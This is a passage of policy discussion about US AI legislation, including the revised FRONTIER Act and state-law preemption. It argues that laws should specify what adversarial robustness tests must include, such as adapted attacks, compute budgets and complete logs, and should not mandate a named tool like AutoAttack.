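| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Left to a regulator |

In July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act as setting a single national standard, meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill has since been revised and would now leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to satisfy several sets of tests. Shared formats and public tools would then save more work than under a single standard, because the developer could run a test once and send the same log to every regulator.

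A good reason not to name a tool in a law is that the tool may miss weaknesses that other tests expose. A law written in 2020, for example, might have required AutoAttack, which some networks withstand even though adaptive attacks break them. Legislators could instead specify what any acceptable test must include, such as an attack designed for the model, a stated computing budget, human checks on the judge and a complete log. A regulator could then update the list of approved tools each year without waiting for a new law.
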